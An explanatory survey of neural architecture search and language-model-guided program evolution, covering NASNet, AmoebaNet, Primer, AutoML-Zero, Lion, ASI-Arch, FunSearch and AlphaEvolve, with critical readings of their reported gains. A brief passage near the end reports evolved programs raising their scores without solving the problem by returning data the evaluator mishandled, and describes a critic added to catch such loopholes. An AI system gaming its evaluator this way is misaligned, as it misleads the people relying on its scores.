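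Sharing weights makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and that no architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must also suit the others. The search may therefore reject a design that would have done very well with its own weights.

### The first large searches

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), presented at a conference in 2017, started the modern wave of research on architecture search. A controller network generated each architecture as a sequence of choices, such as the number and size of filters in each layer. The program trained the architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and rewarded the controller according to the architecture's accuracy. After the program had trained 12,800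 architectures, the best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, close to the 3.46% of DenseNet-BC, one of the best human designs.

The search ran on 800 GPUs. A later paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), says it took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days in total and 1.75 for each architecture. That paper misprints the unit as GPU-hours, but *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) correctly gives it as GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says the search took two weeks, which would halve the total.

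The 2017 search took only 2,000 GPU-days, with faster chips and a much narrower search space. Zoph and colleagues decided in advance that the network would be a stack of repeated modules, called cells. They used the search to design just two types of cell from 13 operations already common in published networks. They then stacked more copies of the cells for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The resulting network, NASNet, labelled 82.7% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design.

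*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) applied evolution to the same search space, using a population of 100 networks. In each cycle the program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with a small mutation, trained the copy and removed the oldest network. A mutation moved one connection inside a cell or replaced one operation with another. The algorithm did not use recombination.

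Removing the oldest network rather than the worst helps guard against lucky scores. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores high. If the program removed only the worst networks, that architecture could keep producing offspring for the rest of the run. When every network is eventually removed, an architecture lasts only if its copies also score well when retrained.

Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The rules for building the two cells allow about 3 × 10^29 combinations, many of them equivalent, so each run tried only a tiny fraction of them. At peak speed, the GPUs would have performed about 10^21 FLOP per run, twenty orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

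Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions. Evolution reached half the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. Both methods beat random search and ended with similar accuracy, but the evolved networks needed less computation to process an image.

AmoebaNet-A, the best network from these runs, was the first evolved network to surpass human designs on ImageNet. NASNet, which was found by reinforcement learning, had already done so. With 87 million parameters, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8%, compared with 81.3% and 81.5% for two hand-designed networks of similar size. An enlarged version with 469 million parameters set a record of 83.9%. None of the hand-designed networks in the comparison was nearly that large, so the record is weaker evidence of what evolution contributed than the comparison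 at similar size.

### Random search as a rival

Zoph and colleagues had already noticed that random search did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning in their new search space, and they called random search "a difficult baseline to beat". But many later papers compared their methods with very weak versions of random search. Pham and colleagues, for example, evaluated a single random architecture.

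*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search more fairly. One version trained more than 700 random architectures and stopped the poor ones early. Another trained a set of shared weights, as in ENAS, but picked architectures at random instead of with a controller. The table compares these versions with other methods on CIFAR-10. These networks were trained with cutout, which hides part of each training image, so the errors are lower than those above.

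| Network or method | How the architecture was chosen | GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | By hand, with 26 million parameters | – | 2.31% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent on a blend of operations | 5 | 2.76% |
| Li and Talwalkar, shared weights | At random | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
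| Li and Talwalkar, early stopping | At random | 9 | 3.03% |

The figures for PyramidNet and ENAS are best results, and the rest are averages. Random search with shared weights came within 0.3 percentage points of evolution using about a three-hundredth of the computation, although the two used different search spaces. When Li and Talwalkar repeated this random search six times, the error ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so a 0.1-point difference between two published methods could easily be chance. They also checked 12 papers on architecture search from leading conferences and found that none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

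Evolution beat random search when Real and colleagues compared them in the same search space, so selection helps. But people had done much of the design work before either search began. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) explains that building knowledge about good networks into the search space makes the search easier, which is why simple methods can compete. When the operations and layout are both well tested, many random combinations work well.

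### Searching for better transformers

The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, was a human design. Two years later David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, also at Google, used evolution to improve it. They put the original transformer into the starting population, so the search began from a strong design instead of random ones. They scored candidates on English-to-German translation and gave more training only to those that had done well enough so far.

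The result, the Evolved Transformer, matched the translation quality of the original large Transformer with about 38% fewer parameters. The search also became a well-known example of the environmental impact of AI research. Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's data, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. Much of the difference arose because the 2019 estimate assumed full-sized models, while the search had tested small ones.

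In 2021 So and colleagues searched at a lower level, using evolution to change the basic operations of a transformer's program, such as additions and multiplications. Most of the advantage of the resulting model, Primer, came from two modifications that are easy to copy. One squares the output of the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers to mix information from neighbouring words.

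So and colleagues reported that Primer could match a standard transformer of 500 million parameters with about a quarter of the training computation. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third. Savings this large would be very valuable to any developer. Few adopted the complete design, which suggests that developers didn't find the same savings in their own systems. Improvements to transformers often fail to carry over to other implementations. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues reimplemented many published modifications in one codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference.

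### Evolving the learning rule

All these searches relied on gradient descent. AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang, So and Le presented in 2020, tested whether evolution could discover it. Each candidate program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions, each of which used one of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

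The researchers scored the programs on small problems, such as telling apart two classes of simplified CIFAR-10 images. Evolution first found linear models, then ways to train them by gradient descent, and eventually a small neural network with two layers of weights and the rule for passing errors backwards through it. It added techniques that people had also invented, such as putting noise into the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified about 84% of the images correctly, compared with 82% for a hand-designed network of similar size.

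AutoML-Zero is unusually relevant to the evolutionary route to general AI because evolution produced a learning method, as it did in nature. But its problems were tiny, and people had divided each program into three parts and chosen a list of operations suited to neural networks. Its open search space was also much harder to search than NASNet's. Even on a simple task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, so random search was hopeless. Evolution succeeded because the computer could test thousands of these small programs every second, which it could not do with programs that take hours to evaluate.

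A search that began with a good human design went further. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, evolved an optimiser, the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They started from AdamW, the standard choice, and spent about 3,000 days of computing on Google's AI chips. They then simplified the winning program by hand and called it Lion. For each weight θ with gradient g, Lion keeps a running average m and calculates:

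c = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

θ_new = θ − η × (sign(c) + λ × θ)

m_new = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here η is the step size and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Only the sign of c matters, so apart from the λ term every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Lion stores one running average for every weight, while AdamW stores two. For a model with 100 billion weights, storing one fewer average at four bytes per weight saves 400 gigabytes of memory.

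Chen and colleagues reported that Lion trained some image classifiers with as little as a fifth of the computation AdamW needed, and did about as well or slightly better on language models. Later in 2023, Jean Kaddour and colleagues tested it on language models with a fixed amount of computing time and found that its advantage disappeared when the standard method used a proper schedule of step sizes. Evolution had found a useful variation on a known idea, since Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues had analysed updates that use only the sign of the gradient in 2018.

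### Language models as designers

By 2023 some researchers had begun to replace random mutation with language models that read about earlier results and write the code for a new architecture. The best-known example is ASI-Arch. The first version of its paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025), called the system artificial superintelligence for AI research. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more restrained.

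ASI-Arch searched for better forms of linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, each word attends to all the words before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, so the computation grows in proportion to the length, but the model may lose details. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. In each round, one language model proposed a change and wrote the code, another part of the system trained the network, and a third analysed the results for use in the next round.

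The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on the system's combined measure. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters each and compared their average accuracy on 14 tests. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days.

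| Architecture | Average accuracy | Gain over DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, human design | 51.04% | – |
| Gated DeltaNet, human design | 50.46% | −0.58 |
| Mamba2, human design | 51.38% | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-Arch finalist | 52.01% | +0.97 |
| Worst ASI-Arch finalist | 51.11% | +0.07 |

The best finalist's gain is nearly three times Mamba2's, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, but it is less than one percentage point. Some early readers suspected that the winners had simply been lucky, and the table gives some support to that. Gated DeltaNet scores below the design it was meant to improve, and about four-fifths of its shortfall comes from one of the 14 tests. If one test can move the average by half a point, small differences in the average don't mean much. On the six tests the search had not used, the finalists gained only 0.29 points on average, compared with 0.77 on the others.

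Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because all five finalists predicted the text of Wikipedia articles better than any of the three human designs, and that measure averages over a very large number of words. A bigger problem is that the finalists need more computation for each word. They trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory. Every network was trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have been trained on more if each design had been given the same computing time.

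The first version of the paper also announced a "scaling law" for scientific discovery, because the number of record-setting architectures grew steadily with the computation spent. That growth doesn't show that the designs were getting better, since a count of designs that beat a fixed baseline will grow steadily whenever the success rate stays the same. Xu and colleagues' other data do show that the designs improved.

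A follow-up system, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), applies the approach to training data and training algorithms as well as architectures. For linear attention, it again starts with about 150 notes from 100 human-written papers.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stricter experiment with a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a profile in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and a private record of its own work. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had recently succeeded but left some for the rest.

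The agents started with Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design, and had 80 attempts. Reviewers and technical checks eliminated some proposals, and 63 candidates reached evaluation. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues gave all the networks the same total training computation and rejected any that took more than 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that holds information relevant to every query. It updates this memory first, then uses the original memory to fit the remaining error.

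| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | Best of three earlier designs | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 53.90% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Answering questions from real documents | 33.17% | 33.41% |

The new design does slightly better on every line. The improvement measured during the search was much larger. At 150 million parameters, scores on the quick retrieval test that guided the agents rose from 29% to 50%, but scores on the full version rose only from 26% to 30%. Common-sense reasoning improved slightly on the quick test and got slightly worse on the full one. When a search picks the highest of 63 scores, that score will tend to overstate how good the design is.

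Four agents developed Context-First DeltaNet. One added the new memory, another changed what it represented, and a third adjusted the size of its corrections. A further revision improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval, and a fourth agent concluded from this that the order of the updates should be reversed. When Liu and colleagues removed the profiles, the search made no progress after its 22nd attempt, and its best score was about half as high. They seem to have run each version only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

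The biggest difference from AmoebaNet is the number of candidates tested, 63 compared with 20,000. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 150 million parameters and about 13.5 billion tokens, one candidate takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and 63 take about 8 × 10^20. This is close to the 10^21 FLOP of an AmoebaNet run. The language models reasoned about which changes to propose, so the search could test fewer candidates and use about 200 times as much computation on each. The estimate excludes the computation used for the agents' reasoning and for training GPT-6 Astra.

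### A comparison with biological mutations

Spiro (2026) argues in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* that architectures change in the way organisms do. If so, biologists' data on mutations might help to predict how fast a search will progress. The paper collects 935 ablations from 161 publications. An ablation removes or alters one part of a finished network to see how much that part contributes. Of the 568 ablations that removed a whole component, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% made it better. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, only 3–5% of mutations are beneficial.

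Spiro concludes that the distribution of effects has the same shape in AI as in biology, and that the larger share of beneficial changes measures the advantage of human foresight over blind mutation. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- An ablation isn't a proposed improvement. Researchers remove a component mainly to show that it was useful, so the results don't measure how often a new idea helps.
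- Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. The hand-collected ones were all removals, and none was beneficial. Spiro says the extracted data contain more improvements because they include substitutions, but the 13% figure is for removals alone. Extraction errors could explain at least some of it.
- Data on individual mutations existed for only two of the biological cases. For the others, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries and compared the AI data with those.
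- The paper says that a number describing the shape of the AI distribution, 0.65, falls within a biological range that it gives as 0.2 to 0.6.

Spiro acknowledges that deliberately adding faults to ordinary software also produces a distribution with many harmful changes and a few extreme ones. The resemblance may therefore arise in any complicated system of interdependent parts. Spiro also fits a curve to the number of named architectures, which had reached 125 by 2024, and predicts that it will level off at about 142. ASI-Arch produced 105 new designs in one project, so the forecast depends heavily on what counts as a separate architecture.

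### What frontier models owe to search

People invented most of the main components in the published designs of open models. These include the transformer; mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each word; and the usual methods for encoding word order. People also invented the optimisers AdamW and Muon. Moonshot used a modified form of Muon, the newer of the two, to train Kimi K2 in 2025.

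Automated search has contributed some smaller parts of neural networks. Many open models, including the Llama and DeepSeek families, use the Swish activation function. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found it by automated search in 2017, although Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had described the same function in 2016. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use Primer's squared ReLU.

Search has been more useful for making existing models more efficient. Nvidia's Puzzle system takes a trained language model, prepares more efficient alternatives for each layer and searches for the best combination that fits a given chip. In 2024 it turned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 51 billion that ran about twice as fast and kept nearly all of its accuracy. The search used mathematical programming rather than evolution, and it started from a model that people had designed and trained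 with gradient descent.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much automated search went into them. The public evidence suggests that people designed the main structure of today's language models and used search to refine it.

### Whether the search space sets the limit

A common explanation for this modest record is that people built the search spaces by hand, and a search cannot find a design outside its space. Image recognition fits this explanation well. NASNet's search space offered convolutions, pooling and simple connections but not attention, so a search of it could not have produced the vision transformer, an attention-based design that researchers at Google introduced in 2020. The vision transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, while AmoebaNet reached 83.9%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because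 the vision transformer had first trained on 300 million other images.

If the search space sets the limit, different search methods should also reach about the same level within it. Real and colleagues observed this with evolution and reinforcement learning, which approached the same final accuracy. Enlarging the space should then allow further progress. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports an example from a system that improves a small language model's training program. A language model chooses which settings to vary, such as width, depth and step size, and a statistical model guides the search among them. Progress stalled, then resumed after the language model added or changed some of the settings.

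*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) automates the design of the search space, which was done by hand in the older method. A language model designs an initial architecture and decides which parts of it may vary, and a conventional algorithm then searches the variations. The language model, however, learned from human work what a sensible search space looks like.

A larger search space can also make results worse. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compared an agent that could change a small network's architecture with one that could change only training settings. On molecules written as strings of text, the agent with more freedom did worse. The standard architecture was probably close to optimal for such simple data, so changing it wasted experiments.

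ASI-Arch had no fixed list of operations, but its best designs still relied mostly on gates and convolutions, which were already common. When Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace where the ideas in the 105 best architectures came from, it attributed 49% to the human literature, 45% to the system's earlier experiments and under 7% to original thinking. Liu and colleagues' agents could redesign the memory but not the network's depth, its width or the layers around the memory.

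The computation needed to test designs also limits the search, and a wider space requires more tests. Large language models take months to train, so researchers have to judge designs from small versions, and an idea that helps only at large scale will look useless. AutoML-Zero's search space included gradient descent, but good programs were so rare that evolution could succeed only if each test took a fraction of a second. Researchers can search a wide space with few trials if a language model proposes the designs, but the search then depends on what people have already written about neural networks.

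## Evolving programs with language models

Language models can help evolve ordinary programs as well as neural networks. In language-model-guided evolution, a model writes each new variant of a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the better programs become starting points for later ones. Google has used the method to run its data centres more efficiently, and mathematicians have used it to improve on long-standing records. Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from evolution and how much from the language model.

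### Why random changes break code

The line of Python "total = total + price" has 21 characters, and each could change to any of 94 other printable characters, so there are nearly 2,000 possible one-character mutations. Most of them misspell a name or break the grammar, and the program stops with an error. Others let the program run but make it do the wrong thing. Changing a letter in the first word creates a new variable and leaves the total unchanged, and changing the plus sign to a minus subtracts the price. An improvement, such as a faster method, usually takes several coordinated changes, and the program may not work until all of them are made.

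Genetic programming, which Koza used to evolve circuits, avoids most syntax errors by swapping whole expressions instead of characters. But Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticEvolve* that its mutations still change code without regard to what the code computes. Such a search has to test enormous numbers of variants, as AutoML-Zero did with its tiny programs.

Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so the program variants they write usually run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program in earlier runs, repeating each prompt ten times. For a typical prompt, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. The model can also use information that random mutation doesn't use, such as a description of the problem and the scores of earlier attempts.

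However, each variant takes much more computation to write. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with conventional local search, which might look for a good network of points and lines by adding or removing one line at a time. With the same amount of computation, a language model may propose thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. One advantage is that it searches among programs that generate networks rather than among the networks themselves. Short programs can describe many of the best mathematical objects, because these are regular, but cannot describe a great many mediocre ones, so the search avoids many of the places where a conventional search gets stuck.

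### FunSearch

In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to mutate programs that controlled simulated robots. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. The user wrote most of a program and left one crucial function for FunSearch to evolve. FunSearch prompted a language model with a few of the better versions, and the model wrote another.

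One of the problems concerned the maximum size of a cap set, which is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate can take three values. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. It also found new rules for packing items into bins as they arrive.

FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model and evolved functions of at most 10–20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and typically needs only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. It can also spend hours testing one candidate, while FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, called the drop in samples "remarkable and unexpected" in *Some comments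 on AlphaEvolve* and wanted to know how the team had achieved it. Better language models are probably part of the explanation, since AlphaEvolve improves with stronger models and FunSearch did not.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user provides a program that runs, however crudely, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. It then repeats five steps:

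1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers. A language model can suggest further instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent exactly and gives a replacement for it. The original version used two models, with the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash producing many ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro contributing occasional better ones.
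4. The evaluator tests the edited program on small or easy cases, and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising. This "cascade" eliminates faulty programs early. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity.
5. The program and its scores go into the database.

Novikov and colleagues give an example of an edit to a program that trains an image classifier. The language model adds layers and replaces the optimiser Adam with AdamW, with the stated reason that AdamW is generally the better choice. The model learned this from human research, whereas random mutation would have to find it by trial.

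The database draws on two older techniques for keeping a population varied. One is MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. A long program with a moderate score can then survive until a better long program replaces it. The other technique divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a single population can settle on the first good solution before exploring other promising approaches. Most systems with islands occasionally copy good programs from one island to another.

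If the evaluator returns several scores, AlphaEvolve chooses one at random each time it selects a parent, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Programs that are excellent by one measure and poor by another can therefore still be selected. Novikov and colleagues found that adding measures often improved results even on the measure they cared about, perhaps because the language model was shown a wider range of good programs.

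### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is divided into four 2×2 blocks. Applying it first to the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

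AlphaEvolve did so indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. Finding a method is equivalent to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, one for each multiplication. The researchers started with an ordinary program that looks for such sums by gradient descent. Over the course of 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole or half values. The evaluator rounded the numbers before checking them, so the resulting methods are exact. The evolved programs reduced the number of multiplications for 14 sizes of matrix, for example from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix.

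AlphaEvolve's record for 4×4 matrices holds only among methods that, like Strassen's, can be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement was too broad in describing Strassen's algorithm as the best previously known for 4×4 matrices. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman got the number down to 46 in 1970. Both methods assume that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they don't work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively.

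Davis doubted that the result had much practical value. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For real matrices the true count would be between 50 and 144. Later in 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this objection with a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers. The gain is still small. Applied repeatedly to n×n matrices, the method takes a number of steps proportional to about n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. Other known methods have exponents of about 2.37 but are too cumbersome to use in practice.

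### Savings in Google's computing

Google's data centres assign a constant stream of jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if its processors are idle, so that processing capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores every machine able to take a job. If c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, then

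score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 GB of free memory has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 free processors and 64 GB has m = 0.125 and scores about −4.9. The rule picks the first machine because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory, leaving neither stranded.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
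|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | The rule Google was using | 0.7% of its computing capacity recovered |
| Multiplying matrices when training Gemini | Rules by Google's experts | 23% faster on average |
| Attention code for running a transformer | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| Preparing data for that code | Code already optimised by a compiler | 15% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | A highly optimised human design | Unnecessary bits removed |

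The first two results are well supported. Novikov and colleagues tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain. They evolved the matrix rule on half the matrix shapes Google's programmers needed and tested it on the other half. It shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the operation it sped up had taken only about 5% of the training time. The work took days instead of the months engineers had typically spent on it.

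The circuit change is less impressive because the software that turns such designs into physical layouts made the same improvement independently, though the chip's designers did confirm that the change was correct. The change also answers one of Davis's doubts. He had found no sign that AlphaEvolve had evolved anything except Python, and the circuit was written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

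Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reported a year of further uses. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in identifying genetic variants by 30%. Its changes to a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids raised the share of cases with workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. It also cut the excess data that Google's database Spanner writes to storage by 20%. Two outside customers also reported gains: the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and FM Logistic improved the efficiency of its routes by 10.4%. Chip designers now use AlphaEvolve regularly, and the next generation of Google's AI chips includes one of its circuits, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called "counterintuitive yet efficient".

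These are the company's own figures for successes it selected, and it gives too little detail about most of them to judge how good the earlier version was. They are some evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful well beyond mathematics, which Davis had seen little reason to expect. But in every case where the company describes the work, AlphaEvolve improved a program or design that had a measurable score.

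### Open mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. For instance, it arranged 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592, and mathematicians have proved only that the maximum cannot exceed 868.

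Davis noted that the team had published only the 13 problems with improved results. He asked for the others, and for how much human effort and computing the work had taken. The follow-up by Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues covers 67 problems and describes the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in most cases, improved it in several and fell short in others.

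For most of these problems, the evolved program searched for an answer instead of constructing one directly. It started from the best object found so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. A single call to the language model could therefore start a fast conventional search through millions of objects. Programs that made large, rough improvements tended to do well early in a run, and programs that made fine adjustments did well later.

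AlphaEvolve can also look for a construction that works for every size of a problem. For example, it found a general construction for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional spaces with finitely many points. This slightly improved the known bound. Deep Think, a Gemini system for mathematical reasoning, proved the construction correct, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

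Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. In one experiment, it had to remove as many points as possible from a finite plane while keeping a certain property. If the plane has q points on each side, AlphaEvolve at first removed only about q × log q. After the researchers told it that removing about q^1.5 was possible, which is far more when q is large, it soon found ways to do so. Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

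It could also be cheap. On one problem about the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself, many runs with the cheapest language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Adding some of its suggestions to those of a stronger model sometimes helped, perhaps because they made the population more varied.

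*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) describes more of the human work involved. Over three months, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. Before that, Google's specialists had spent many months learning how to state problems so that the search made progress. Some programs raised their scores without solving anything, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. The interface therefore includes a test run and an automated critic that checks for known loopholes before a long experiment begins.

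In theoretical computer science, small structures called gadgets help prove that a problem is hard. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found more complex gadgets than people had found. Combining these gadgets with existing theory immediately gave new theorems about dividing a network into several groups with as many connections as possible between them.

### Does the evolutionary part matter?

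Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about touching spheres. On both problems, results got worse when they left background information out of the prompt or when the language model always started from the original program instead of earlier successes. On the matrix problem, results also got worse when they used only a small language model, evolved just one function, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions.

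These tests show that building on earlier programs helped, at least on two problems. But the researchers did not compare the system with a simpler method that also builds on earlier programs, so the tests do not show whether it needs islands, a grid or a sophisticated way of choosing parents.

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers mostly study open counterparts. The best known are OpenEvolve, by Asankhaya Sharma, and ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling uses a language model to generate many separate programs and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling adds a few generations, in which the model is given a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. New programs can therefore build on earlier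 ones, but none are selected by score until the end.

Each method had a budget of 20 dollars per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. The table shows six of the nine problems and includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
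|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
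| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

The comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, because the experiments were expensive, and some of the differences are tiny. AlphaEvolve is far ahead on the touching spheres problem, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so these results don't show that 20 dollars of sampling can replace it. But it is hard to dismiss the critique as hostile, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research there.

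Gideoni and colleagues found that the formulation of a problem mattered more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem to make a larger class of functions easier to search, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The prompt also mattered. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

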